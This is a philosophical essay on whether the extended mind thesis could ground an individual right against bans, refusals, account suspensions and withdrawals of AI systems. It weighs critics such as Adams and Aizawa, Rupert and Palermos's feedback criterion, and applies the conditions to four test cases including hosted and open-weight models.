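# The Extended Mind Thesis and Individual Rights Against Restrictions on AI Use

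## The extended mind thesis and the argument for a right to use AI

The extended mind thesis is the claim in the philosophy of mind that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. The usual example is a notebook, but a phone or a computer program might also qualify. Andy Clark and David Chalmers named the thesis and gave its best-known defence in *The extended mind* (1998).

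Most of the debate since then has been about what minds are. In *Relational equality for extended minds*, Matilda Carter (2025) finds comparatively little work on what the thesis would mean for how people should treat one another. AI makes that question practical. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied the thesis to AI tools in *AI Extenders* (2019), and Clark discussed generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025).

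If an AI system can be part of its user's mind, a law, court order or company decision that stops the person from using it might interfere with that mind. Many lawyers and philosophers hold that people have a right against interference with their minds. Together, these ideas suggest a right to keep using the system.

Parts of this argument are already in print. In *Reality+*, Chalmers writes that on the extended view, stealing a smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft, a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*. Orestis Palermos suggests the same about damaging someone's laptop in Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023). Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, come closest to applying the idea to restrictions on AI. They argue that companies and regulators that cut short or correct people's long-running use of chatbots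 may be intervening in those people's thinking, and owe a justification they have not given.

### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers start from the computer game Tetris, whose players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it does some of the thinking they would otherwise do in their heads. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. They consider the implant's work clearly on a par with mental rotation, and they think the button differs from the implant only in being outside the skull. They do not accept that difference as a reason to treat the two differently,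 because whether the skull matters is the question in dispute.

Clark and Chalmers draw from such cases what philosophers now call the parity principle. It holds that a part of the world is part of a cognitive process if it functions as a process we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head. The principle compares roles, so the outside part does not have to understand anything or be conscious. Clark and Chalmers allow that conscious experience may well occur only in the head.

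Clark and Chalmers use the story of Otto and Inga to answer a critic who accepts this about processes but insists that beliefs and memories are internal. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for her.

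Their main reason is that we explain Inga's walk by what she wants and believes, and can explain Otto's the same way. If we deny Otto the belief, we have to add a fact about what his notebook contains to the explanation of nearly everything he does. Clark and Chalmers think this is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him from the skin inward but whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to a different street, so they conclude that he holds a different belief.

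Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that someone could take Otto's notebook away, while Inga's memory is safer. They answer that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that she temporarily loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk, yet no one concludes that she has no beliefs. In their view, it is enough that the information is available in most situations where Otto needs it. They treat the risk of losing the notebook as a minor difficulty about what counts as a belief, but that risk is the main subject of an argument about restrictions.

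Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make the word "belief" fit:

- Otto uses the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it bears on what he is doing.
- He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

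They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They regard the other three features as crucial. The case for calling an outside resource part of the mind weakens gradually as the resource loses these features, and some intermediate cases may have no definite answer. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of the criteria for most people, though they thought certain computer files might pass. They also allowed that another person could serve the same function as the notebook, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Clark later restated the test with three conditions, which Carter gives as reliable and typical use, more or less automatic endorsement, and access when required. Carter considers this a high threshold that few things meet.

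Near the end of the article, Clark and Chalmers say that in some cases interfering with a person's surroundings may matter morally as much as interfering with the person, but they do not develop the point.

### Support and extension

Carter separates the article's modest claim from its strong one. The modest claim, about cognitive support, is that people rely on outside aids to think and often do with them what they could not do alone. Carter calls this "virtually irrefutable" and cites as evidence the computer, word processor and searchable notes used to write the paper. The strong claim, about genuine extension, is that a person can integrate some aids so deeply that they become parts of the mind. This claim is much more controversial, and critics have objected that attaching a thing to a thinker does not make it part of the thinking.

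Philosophers who accept that outside things support the mind, but deny that they are part of it, often speak of "embedded" cognition. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) distinguish this view, on which mental states depend causally on outside things, from the extended view, on which outside things can realise mental states, as neurons do. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* likewise distinguishes the two views by whether parts of what we call the environment are literally parts of the mind.

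Evidence that people do worse without an AI system shows that the system helped them, but does not establish whether it was part of their minds. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external component lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. As summarized in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe "AI extenders" as systems so tightly coupled to the user's thinking that the user would lose the abilities they provide if they were removed. But removing a tool that merely supports thinking also lowers performance. An accountant works more slowly without a spreadsheet, whether or not the spreadsheet was part of the accountant's mind.

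The distinction also affects what a person stands to lose. Carter derives an interest, or a stake in how things go, from each claim. Because tools support thinking, everyone has an interest in surroundings that help them think in pursuit of ends they value. Smashing a smartwatch that held reminders set back Carter's interest, while the closure of the social network Bebo, which held old posts, made almost no difference. If some tools are parts of the mind, people have a further interest in what happens to those tools, because destroying Otto's notebook would destroy part of who Otto is. Carter adds that having an interest does not settle how much it weighs or what anyone may demand because of it, so the argument needs rights to justify demands.

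### The vocabulary of rights

"A right to use AI" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* uses a person's right over a computer as an example. The owner has a privilege to use the computer, which means only that the owner has no duty not to use it. The owner also has a claim that others leave it alone, and every claim places a duty on someone else. The privilege doesn't extend to breaking into other people's computers, and the claim may not prevent the state from taking the computer as evidence in a criminal case. The argument about AI needs a claim against interference, because a privilege alone would leave others free to interfere.

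Moral rights rest on moral reasons, legal rights rest on a society's law, and a person can have either without the other. The right to mental integrity, a right against nonconsensual interference with one's mind, exists in both forms. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for each person's "physical and mental integrity", and several philosophers defend such a right as a moral one. Tesink and colleagues note that the legal texts that protect mental integrity do not explain what it is.

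A negative right, such as the right against assault, entitles its holder to be left alone, while a positive right, such as a right to welfare assistance, entitles its holder to some good or service. The line can be hard to draw with AI. When a person runs an AI program at home, the government respects a negative right by not interfering. But a company that runs an AI service for a customer is supplying something, so a duty to keep supplying it looks more like one that a positive right would impose.

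Who bears the duty also matters. Constitutional rights typically bind governments, so they leave a private company free to close an account. A moral right can bind everyone, as a child's right against abuse does. The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel, quoted by Tesink and colleagues, defend a right that protects the mind against severe interference "by the state and third parties", which would include companies. A user may therefore have a good complaint against a legislature but not against a developer, or the reverse.

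Finally, acting against a right is not always wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. We infringe a right when we bring about what the holder has a right against, and we violate it when we also act wrongly in doing so. Thomson imagines a child who will die without a drug. The only available supply is in a locked box on the porch of its owner, who is out of town and cannot be contacted in time. Breaking the box open and giving the child the drug infringes the owner's property rights but, in Thomson's judgment, violates none of them, because the child's need overrides them. The rights still matter, since whoever broke the box must at least offer to pay towards the damage.

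Thomson calls a right more stringent the more it takes to override it. The child's need overrides a right over a box, but it would not override a person's right not to be killed. She suspects that a right's stringency can also vary with its holder's circumstances. Some philosophers say instead that rights have built-in exceptions, so the box's owner never had a right that covered this emergency. Thomson answers that this would leave the duty to compensate the owner unexplained.

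### Kinds of restriction on AI use

Restrictions on AI differ in who imposes them and in what they do to the user. Distinguishing open-weight models from hosted ones helps in sorting these restrictions. A model's weights are the numerical values that training produces. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can download and run it. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it over the internet.

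| Restriction | Who can impose it | What changes for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on running a model | A legislature, a regulator or a court | Running a copy becomes unlawful, even on the user's own machine |
| Limit on who may use a model | A legislature or the developer | Some people have access; others, such as minors or people without approval, have none |
| Refusal built into a model | The developer, sometimes because a law requires it | The user keeps the system, which declines certain requests |
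| Account suspension | The company, sometimes on a court's order | One person loses access, perhaps along with stored conversations |
| Withdrawal | The company | Everyone loses a system they had been using |
| Decision not to release | The developer, or a government that forbids release | Nobody outside the developer gains access |

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 people, according to Bye and Kuhlmann. They say that those who protested did so because something in the interaction mattered to them, not because they were confused about what they had been talking to.

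Some measures are milder than any in the table. Bye and Kuhlmann describe break reminders that appear mid-conversation, and systems that flag messages as sensitive and pass them to a different model. In the second case, the user still gets an answer, but from a model they did not choose.

Governments and companies also influence one another, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a restriction. China's 2026 rules for AI services that imitate human interaction prohibit designing a service to create emotional dependence. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, major platforms responded by removing their companion features, and millions of users lost the interactions they had built up. A user who wanted to complain would have to decide whether to complain about the state, which banned a way of designing products, or the companies, which chose to remove the features.

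### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument for a right to use AI runs as follows:

1. This AI system is part of this person's mind.
2. People have a right against interference with their minds.
3. The restriction interferes with this person's mind by acting on this AI system.
4. Nothing weighty enough justifies the interference.

Therefore the restriction violates this person's right.

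In Thomson's terms, the premises about the mind, the right and the interference together show that a restriction infringes a right, and the premise about justification shows that it also violates that right. Someone can therefore accept that a system is part of its user's mind and still defend a restriction on it, by showing that a strong enough reason overrides the right. Palermos, who is sympathetic to the thesis, raises the possibility that preventing a terrorist attack would justify access to the contents of a device even if those contents are part of someone's mind.

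The argument is also narrower than "a right to use AI" suggests. It concerns one person, one system and one restriction at a time, and another user of the same system might have no claim against the restriction. The argument also works only if "mind" means the same thing throughout. If the right protects only what is inside the head, it does not cover a system just because that system is part of an extended mind.

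Premise 4 raises the question of who bears the burden of proof, since a user can hardly list and refute every possible reason for a restriction. Bye and Kuhlmann place the burden on the institution, which they think must meet a much higher standard when its target is a person rather than a tool. They also argue for a similar conclusion without relying on the premise about the mind. Even if a system only supports a person's thinking, they hold, disrupting it requires a justification proportionate to what the person loses. They base this on cognitive liberty, a claimed right to self-determination over one's own mind.

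### Four test cases

Four cases help show where the argument is stronger and weaker. They differ mainly in who controls the tool and whether the person has a history of using it.

A personal notebook like Otto's belongs to the person who writes in it and contains what they chose to record. No company has to keep it running, and interfering with it means taking, altering or destroying it. Because the notebook involves no AI, it helps separate objections to the extended mind thesis in general from objections that apply only to AI.

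A user controls an open-weight model on their own machine much as they would control the notebook. They have a copy of the weights and need no account, so the developer cannot suspend them or withdraw the copy. A government that wanted to stop them would have to forbid running the model or seize the computer. Unlike the notebook, however, the model mostly produces material the user never wrote down or endorsed.

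A hosted assistant with memory, used daily, may play a role in someone's life closer to that of Otto's notebook, but the user controls much less of it. The company can change the model, add refusals, suspend the account or retire the system. Carter describes the same dependence in rented software and cloud storage generally, where access lasts only as long as the customer can pay and the provider stays in business. In April 2025, for example, LG announced the end of software upgrades for all its phones, and owners who missed the deadline risked being unable to download default applications. Bye and Kuhlmann observe that memory features store a model of the user for personalisation, but the long conversation in which the user was thinking something through can still disappear.

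The last case is a restricted model the person has never used. Suppose a developer offers a powerful model only to approved organisations, or a law limits who may have it, and someone outside the permitted group wants it for research or work. This person has no stored conversations with the model and no habit of consulting it, and has never endorsed anything it produced. The restriction withholds an ability the person hopes to gain.

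## Whether an AI system can be part of its user's mind

Premise 1 is the claim that a particular AI system is part of a particular person's mind. Many philosophers would reject it regardless of what the AI system is like, because they do not accept that even Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Others accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind but doubt that a chatbot is similar enough to the notebook to be part of its user's mind.

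### Being coupled to a mind and being part of one

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have argued since 2001, most fully in their book *The Bounds of Cognition*, that the extended mind thesis rests on a bad inference. Its defenders show that a person and a tool affect each other closely, then conclude that the tool is part of the person's thinking. Adams and Aizawa call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room's temperature changes, and its bending switches the heating on and off. The strip and the room are tightly coupled, but only the strip bends. Similarly, a pencil does no mathematics, even if a mathematician could not finish a long calculation without it.

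Adams and Aizawa also hold that thinking requires representations that have meaning in their own right, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed how to use them. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar distinction, drawn from the philosopher John Searle, to AI. A stop sign understands nothing, and it has a purpose only because people gave it one. A generative model is unusual because it can produce new signs, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think its purposes also derive from people. If Adams and Aizawa are right, the text a model produces is no more part of anyone's thinking than the words in Otto's notebook are.

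Clark has replied that a part of a mind does not have to think by itself. No single neuron knows any mathematics, but neurons are parts of the mathematician's mind because of what they contribute to the whole. On the question of meaning, he imagines a Martian whose brain stores exact images of pages it has read. The words in those images have conventional meanings, but he thinks we would still count the images as part of the Martian's memory. A critic can answer that the Martian's thinking starts only when it reads the stored page, and the two sides then disagree about what memory is.

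The objection is stronger against some arguments for extension than against others. *AI Extenders* defines extenders partly by what the user loses without them, which may include a skill that has declined while the user relied on the extender. Adams and Aizawa could accept that many people depend on AI in this way but deny that this dependence shows anything about where those people's minds end. The objection is weaker against the original argument about Otto, because Clark and Chalmers argue from the role that the notebook entries play in explaining what Otto does. To defend premise 1, then, a user has to show that the system plays the role of a mental state or process.

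### Whether outside aids resemble inner states

Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), argues that inner and outer states differ too much for one science to cover both. Human memory has two well-documented quirks that a notebook lacks. People who have learned a list of word pairs find it harder to learn new partners for the same words, because the old pairs interfere. They also remember material better when they worked out the connections themselves. Otto can cross out one address in his notebook and write down another without interference from the old one. Rupert concludes that a theory of "memory" broad enough to include notebooks would explain very little.

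Rupert prefers the embedded view, which explains the same observations with less change to psychology. A Tetris player presses the button to rotate a piece because seeing the result is quicker than imagining it, and this explanation doesn't require the button to be part of the player's mind. Rupert also points out that psychologists need to follow the same person over time. A child who counts first on her fingers, then on paper and then with a calculator is one developing thinker, and it would be odd to study her as a series of short-lived systems. Similarly, someone who has changed AI assistants three times in a year seems to have kept the same mind while using different tools.

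Clark replies that Rupert compares memory and notebooks in too much detail. A person whose old memories never interfered with new ones would still have a memory, so interference cannot be essential to memory. A later group of theorists, whom Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the second wave, stopped looking for similarity. In their view, outside resources can be useful because they work differently from brains, and what matters is how well the two fit together. The philosopher Richard Heersmink lists several dimensions of fit, including how durable and trusted the resource is, how information flows between it and the person, and how far it has been tailored to that person.

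*AI Extenders* gives another reason to look beyond similarity. The parity principle is hard to apply to an ability no brain has ever had, such as comparing ten thousand documents in a minute. The second-wave approach can handle such abilities, but its dimensions come in degrees, while premise 1 requires a yes-or-no answer. An embedded theorist can also accept every measurement of fit and still decline to call the system part of the user's mind. Rupert's point about economy therefore withstands the replies better than his point about the quirks of memory.

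Some critics argue that Otto's notebook entries are not beliefs, because a person's stored beliefs are connected in a way the entries are not. When Inga learns that the museum has moved, her idea of where to have lunch afterwards may change too, but Otto's page about lunch stays as it was. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, reports that Palermos is willing to concede this point, but argues that Otto's overall process of storing and retrieving information still extends into the notebook, and so his mind does. An AI assistant with memory may do somewhat better than the notebook, since it can connect a new fact to old ones when it composes an answer. But the user's other beliefs will not change until the user reads that answer.

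### Cognitive bloat and the feedback criterion

If a notebook can be part of a mind, perhaps a telephone directory, a library and the whole internet can be too. Philosophers call this worry cognitive bloat. It is especially serious for an argument about rights, because if the mind includes everything a person relies on, almost any regulation interferes with somebody's mind.

Clark and Chalmers's conditions provide one defence against bloat, since few people trust the internet as Otto trusts his notebook. However, they were unsure about the condition that would exclude the most, which is that the person endorsed the information in the past. In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, Palermos (2013) traces both bloat and the coupling objection to the lack of a principled test for when something is part of a cognitive system. He takes his own test from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics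 of how things change over time.

Let *x* stand for the state of a person and *y* for the state of a tool. If the person acts on the tool and the tool does not act back, the two change like this:

*dx/dt = f(x)* and *dy/dt = g(x, y)*

Here we can work out what the person will do without knowing anything about the tool. If each acts on the other, the equations become:

*dx/dt = f(x, y)* and *dy/dt = g(x, y)*

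When a person and a tool continuously affect each other, how each one changes at any moment depends on the current state of the other, so we cannot solve the equation for either one by itself. When the relation is also non-linear, the two contributions do not simply add up, and there may be no way to say how much of the result came from each. Palermos argues that we should then treat the person and the tool as one system. Earlier theorists had treated non-linear relations as enough to extend the mind. Palermos's version is stricter because he holds that continuous two-way interaction is necessary as well as sufficient.

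The interaction has to happen during the task. Suppose a tourist photographs a railway timetable and looks at the picture that evening. Pressing the button changes the state of the camera, and hours later the picture changes what the tourist believes. The two never keep adjusting to each other, so the camera is not part of the tourist's mind. This would be true even if the tourist photographed a timetable every morning. But if a photographer spends ten minutes watching the screen, moving and reframing, the camera might be part of the photographer's mind for those ten minutes.

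Palermos accepts that, by this test, shopping lists and directory services may also fall outside the mind. In the Cardiff University article, he excludes the desk he writes on and the lamp above his head, but includes pen and paper used for hard arithmetic, a laptop used to write an essay, and satellite navigation on a phone. Otto is an awkward case because looking up one address is much like consulting a directory. Palermos appeals to the whole process of memory, but this helps only if Otto's writing and reading over the years amount to continuous interaction, which is doubtful.

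The criterion may also let in too much. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that the account Palermos developed with the philosopher Adam Carter is open to cognitive bloat in a way earlier critics had overlooked, and that it conflicts with the common assumption that some cognitive processes are entirely neural. Tennis seems to be a problem case. The two players respond to each other continuously and each has to plan around the other, but few people would say that one player's mind includes the opponent. Two-way feedback is therefore more convincing as a necessary condition for an extended mind than as a sufficient one.

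White and Skorburg (2023), in *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, think that many ordinary devices already meet the criterion. For example, an AI dieting app records when, where and with whom someone eats and then makes recommendations. Whether the person follows or ignores the advice changes the records, which leads to new recommendations, so the app could become part of the person's self-control. They admit that it is hard to say what would establish this kind of coupling in a given case, but reply that lawmakers have used contested concepts before, as when the UK extended its animal sentience law to octopuses and crabs while scientists still disagreed about sentience.

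### What is new about generative AI

Unlike Otto's notebook, which contains what Otto put there, a generative model makes contributions of its own. *AI Extenders* treats this as the crucial difference from earlier tools. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo explain it using pottery, which theorists of extended cognition have used to describe how a potter's ideas take shape through handling the clay. With generative AI, they say, it is as if the clay began to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements.

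They also discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's strokes during play. Using it is so effortless that the player doesn't notice how much the racket is doing and feels only that the game is going well. Philosophers have often taken this kind of effortless use as a sign that a tool has become part of its user. The racket would also easily pass the feedback criterion, but neither test shows how far the stroke is still the player's own.

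Clark is more relaxed about such hybrids. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he describes building "hybrid thinking systems" as part of our basic nature, so that working with AI continues something people have always done. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarizes his position as holding that AI systems can in principle function as extended parts of cognition, and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading their own. "In principle" leaves open which systems and which users meet the conditions. Clark has also accepted, with White and colleagues in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (2025), that the original conditions are ill-suited to smart homes and classrooms that learn about people in the background, with no interface for anyone to consult or trust.

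Hernández-Orallo, in *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, imagines a future in which AI has every human skill. People would then work mostly as parts of human-AI hybrids and collectives, and he argues that schools should judge a person's skills by what they add to such teams. How this bears on premise 1 depends largely on whether we call the arrangement a hybrid or a team, since a team member is not part of a colleague's mind, however much the colleague relies on them. *AI Extenders* marks the difference by writing A[E] for a person extended by a system and A + E for a person and a system working side by side.

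Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to illustrate the difference between outsourcing and extension. Someone who has an AI system translate a whole novel has outsourced the work, while someone who works through the text with the system, giving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes, is using it as an extension. They consider the system's lack of autonomy crucial to its being an extension, but "autonomy" can mean either generating one's own goals or working without help. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not generate their own goals. A system without its own goals can still work for hours without anyone's help, which is enough to make translating the novel a case of outsourcing.

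This kind of use is growing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete with 50 percent reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019. As systems improve, people can hand over larger pieces of work, and a smaller share of their AI use may count as extension. Clark and Chalmers could resist part of this conclusion, since they allowed that a trusted person might do for someone what the notebook does for Otto, and a person is at least as autonomous as an AI system.

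A hosted model also differs from the notebook in that its provider can change it. Clark and Chalmers compared tampering with the notebook to surgery on Inga's brain, but such surgery is rare, while companies routinely update and retire models, so an assistant may handle a familiar question differently from one day to the next. A defender of premise 1 will say that the company has altered part of the user's mind, while a critic will say that the user never had the reliable resource that the conditions require. The critic's position is stronger where changes are frequent and unannounced, because reliability depends on what the user can count on in practice. Philosophers are still revising the list of conditions, and Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes adding maintainability.

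Finally, one model may serve millions of people. Calling it a part of millions of minds sounds strange but is not contradictory, just as two people could share a notebook. Chatting with a model normally leaves its weights unchanged, but it adds to the text of that user's conversation, which affects the next reply, and to any memories the system saves. By the feedback criterion, the best candidate for a part of the user's mind is therefore the running conversation, and perhaps the saved memories, although neither can do anything without a model to process it.

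Some AI systems also search an outside store of documents while composing an answer. Margondai and colleagues report that Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes see a structural resemblance between this design and the extended mind thesis. A store of the user's own notes would be the closest thing in current AI to Otto's notebook.

### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo doubt that generative AI fits the category of either extended or social cognition. Theories of extended cognition assume that only the person contributes anything purposeful, which is no longer true with generative AI. Theories of social cognition assume two autonomous agents, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo do not consider a language model to be one. They propose an intermediate category, midtended cognition.

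In their opening example, a conference speaker wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is "too ..." but cannot find the next word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and carries on. The colleague has completed a sentence that expresses the speaker's own opinion. When an AI system plays the colleague's part, midtended cognition takes place if the system's contributions become constitutive of the person's intentional production of something and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result.

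They then sort cases by how finely the user's and the system's contributions are interwoven. They count exchanges of finished products or complete units, such as paragraphs, as conversation, and put most current chatbot use in this category, including asking for a picture and waiting for it. In midtended cognition, which is finer-grained, the system supplies words or strokes while the person is still composing. Programmers who accept suggested code as they type are already close to this. Systems connected directly to the brain would be the extreme case.

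This proposal is more favourable to premise 1 than its scepticism about categories might suggest, because it calls the AI system's role "constitutive". But the system helps to constitute only a particular act of writing or drawing. It does not follow that the system is a lasting part of the user's mind, as Otto's notebook is supposed to be of his. For most chatbot users, the system would not even be part of the act, because they are having what Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call a conversation.

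The requirement of authorship excludes further cases. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or without help. Those who used the model reported the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83 percent of them could not quote accurately from what they had just written. The study was small and another group has published criticisms of its analysis, so it is weak evidence about AI users in general. But it illustrates how someone can produce a text with AI without the text becoming theirs in the sense the definition requires.

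A sense of authorship can also mislead. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they would have said, but also out of laziness or fear that their standards are lower than the machine's. Companies control much of how a system adapts to its user, and the user may be unable to tell whose purposes the adaptation serves.

### Trust and checking

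Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but Margondai and colleagues argue that people should not automatically endorse a language model's output. They cite measurements from 2024 in which models, when asked how confident they were, mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 percent, whether or not they were right. They also describe automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI fail. They conclude that a well-used language model does not meet the classical conditions and is "consulted, not extended".

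They prefer the definition in *AI Extenders*, which does not require automatic endorsement. But that definition is based mainly on dependence and close coupling, so adopting it revives Adams and Aizawa's objection.

At the other extreme, a person may trust an AI system completely and check nothing, but this is not enough to make the system's thinking the person's own. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, discusses the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A DeepMind employee placed the stones where AlphaGo recommended. He endorsed every move, and he could not have played nearly as well without the program. Nyholm asks whether the employee had thereby gained the ability to play Go better than Lee, which is hard to believe. Nyholm suggests that AI may sometimes let people behave as if their intelligence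 had been enhanced, which is a weaker claim than that their minds have been extended.

A person who believes everything an assistant produces may still have an extended mind that works poorly, just as a person with a poor memory still has a memory. The extended mind thesis does not imply that extension is good for anyone. The objection to the uncritical user is therefore stronger as advice about how to use AI than as proof that the system lies outside the user's mind. The AlphaGo case, by contrast, shows that the user also has to contribute to the thinking.

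The feedback criterion makes that contribution central, and it ranks users in almost the opposite order from the original conditions. Suppose two people ask an assistant how a tax rule applies to them. One copies the answer into a form. The other asks for the reasoning, notices a mistake, supplies a missing fact and reaches an answer after twenty minutes. The first person has the better claim under the original conditions that the assistant is part of their mind, because they trust it without question. Palermos's criterion favours the second person, because they and the assistant each kept changing what the other did next. The second person's checking, which counts against extension under the original conditions, is part of the interaction that produces extension under Palermos's criterion.

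The conflict can be softened, because Clark's restated condition requires only that endorsement be more or less automatic. People sometimes doubt their own memories and check them, for instance by going back to see whether the door is locked, and we still count those memories as theirs. Someone who has used a system for months may know that its grammar corrections are nearly always right but its legal references need checking. This person accepts the corrections by default and looks up the references, which seems close to the hygiene Clark recommends. The system could then meet the endorsement condition for some tasks but not others.

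It is unclear how many people use AI in this way. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that covered 936 uses of generative AI, which Margondai and colleagues also cite, people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey cannot show whether that confidence was deserved. Models have improved, and Margondai and colleagues describe them passing expert benchmarks on many well-defined tasks, so trusting them by default on those tasks is more reasonable than it was a few years ago. But a track record applies to a particular version of a system, and an update can make it out of date without the user knowing.

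### How the four cases fare

The table applies Clark and Chalmers's four conditions, and then Palermos's criterion, to the test cases.

| Condition | Personal notebook | Open-weight model on own machine | Hosted assistant with memory, used daily | Restricted model never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, for someone like Otto | If the user relies on it regularly | Yes | No |
| Direct and reliable access | Yes, while it is at hand | Yes, while the machine works | Usually, but the company can change or end it | No |
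| Automatic endorsement | Yes | For tasks on which the user trusts it by default | For tasks on which the user trusts it by default | No |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes | Only material the user supplied or approved | Some saved memories, but few of its answers | No |
| Continuous two-way feedback during a task | Yes when working something out on paper; doubtful for a single look-up | Yes in interactive work; no for a one-off request | Yes in interactive work; no for a one-off request | No |

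The notebook meets the original conditions because Clark and Chalmers designed them around it. It also meets the feedback criterion when someone uses it to work through a proof or redraft a letter, but probably not when they only look up addresses in it.

An open-weight model on the user's own machine can meet Clark and Chalmers's three crucial conditions if the person uses it constantly and has good reason to trust it for the task. Its weights don't change until the user replaces them, so what the user has learned about its errors remains valid. Most of its output fails the past-endorsement condition, so anyone who thinks that condition necessary will exclude nearly all generative AI, apart from stores of the user's own material. The model meets the feedback criterion during close interactive work, such as editing a paragraph line by line, but not when the user requests a finished report.

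The hosted assistant does equally well on feedback, because a feedback loop works the same way whoever owns the computer. It is a weaker candidate than the local model on the original conditions, because the user has less assurance that tomorrow's system will be the one they have learned to trust. Its saved memories are a partial exception. A fact the user told the assistant to remember is quite like an entry in Otto's notebook, but software may also select and summarize what to save, and the user may never have read the result.

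The restricted model meets none of the conditions, because the person does not use it. Access might make it part of their mind in future, but it is not part of their mind now. Premise 1 is therefore false in this case under either set of conditions, so the argument from the extended mind fails.

For the two middle cases, the answer depends on how the individual uses the system, which an outsider may not know. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that users are often better placed than institutions to provide evidence of whether they are extending their thinking, using a helpful support or becoming harmfully dependent. Users know what they do with a system and how often they check it. But the smart racket example is a reason for caution about their evidence, because the player would be poor at judging how much of the stroke was their own.

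The two tests also differ on how long an extension lasts. Otto is supposed to keep his belief about the museum even when his notebook is closed. Palermos's criterion requires a feedback loop, which stops when the user closes the laptop, so an AI system that was part of the user's mind while they drafted a letter would no longer be part of it. A defender of the criterion could reply that the user keeps the extended ability between sessions, as Inga keeps her memories while she sleeps.

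## Whether rights over the mind cover things outside the head

Premise 2 is that people have a right against interference with their minds. Many defenders of this right were thinking about brains, because they were responding to implants and other devices that read or stimulate the brain. So even if an AI system is part of someone's mind, the right may not cover it.

### Levy's ethical parity principle

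In his book *Neuroethics* (2007), the philosopher Neil Levy proposed the ethical parity principle as a way to close this gap. The principle has a strong and a weak version, and Heinrichs (2017) examines both in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*. The strong version holds that the mind extends into a person's surroundings, so altering the external aids they think with is, other things being equal, morally on a par with altering their brain. The weak version does not depend on the extended mind thesis. It treats the two alterations as on a par only to the extent that the reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other.

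The argument for a right to use AI depends on the strong version, under which being part of the mind is enough to determine how others must treat a thing. Under the weak version, a user must first explain what is wrong with altering a brain, perhaps that it destroys an ability the person depends on, and then show that a restriction on AI does the same. If the user can show this, the restriction is objectionable even if the AI system merely supports their thinking, so the argument no longer needs Premise 1.

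Joel Anderson, whose work Heinrichs also discusses, defends a similar principle with an example. A woman has a device that lets her hear and analyse sounds that human ears cannot detect. It would work equally well and feel the same to her whether she carried it or had it implanted. Anderson concludes that the device's location makes no moral difference by itself. He and Levy both accept that surgery adds risks, but those risks are a reason to avoid surgery, whatever the surgeon is implanting.

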